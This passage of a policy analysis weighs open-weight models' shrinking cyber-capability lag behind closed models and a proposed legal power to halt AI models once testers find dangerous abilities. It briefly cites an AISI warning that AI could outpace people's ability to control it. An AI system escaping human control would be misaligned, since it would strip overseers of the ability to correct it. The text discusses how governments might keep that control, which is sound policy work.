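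Models with published weights are another reason for a country to put more emphasis on repairing software than on the power to halt models, if they stay close behind closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If it stays that short, halting a closed model because of its cyber skills will give defenders about half a year before anyone can download a similar one.

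Officials may have to choose before they know which row of the table describes their situation. AISI wrote, in the letter that Burnham read to Parliament and Byrne published, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that it was "highly uncertain" about this. One response would be to pass a halting power now that takes effect only once testers find that a model has reached a specified ability. This would limit opportunities for abuse while the danger was low. It would work well if models gained dangerous abilities step by step, but badly if the first sign of danger were an accident or if a developer had kept its strongest model from the testers.
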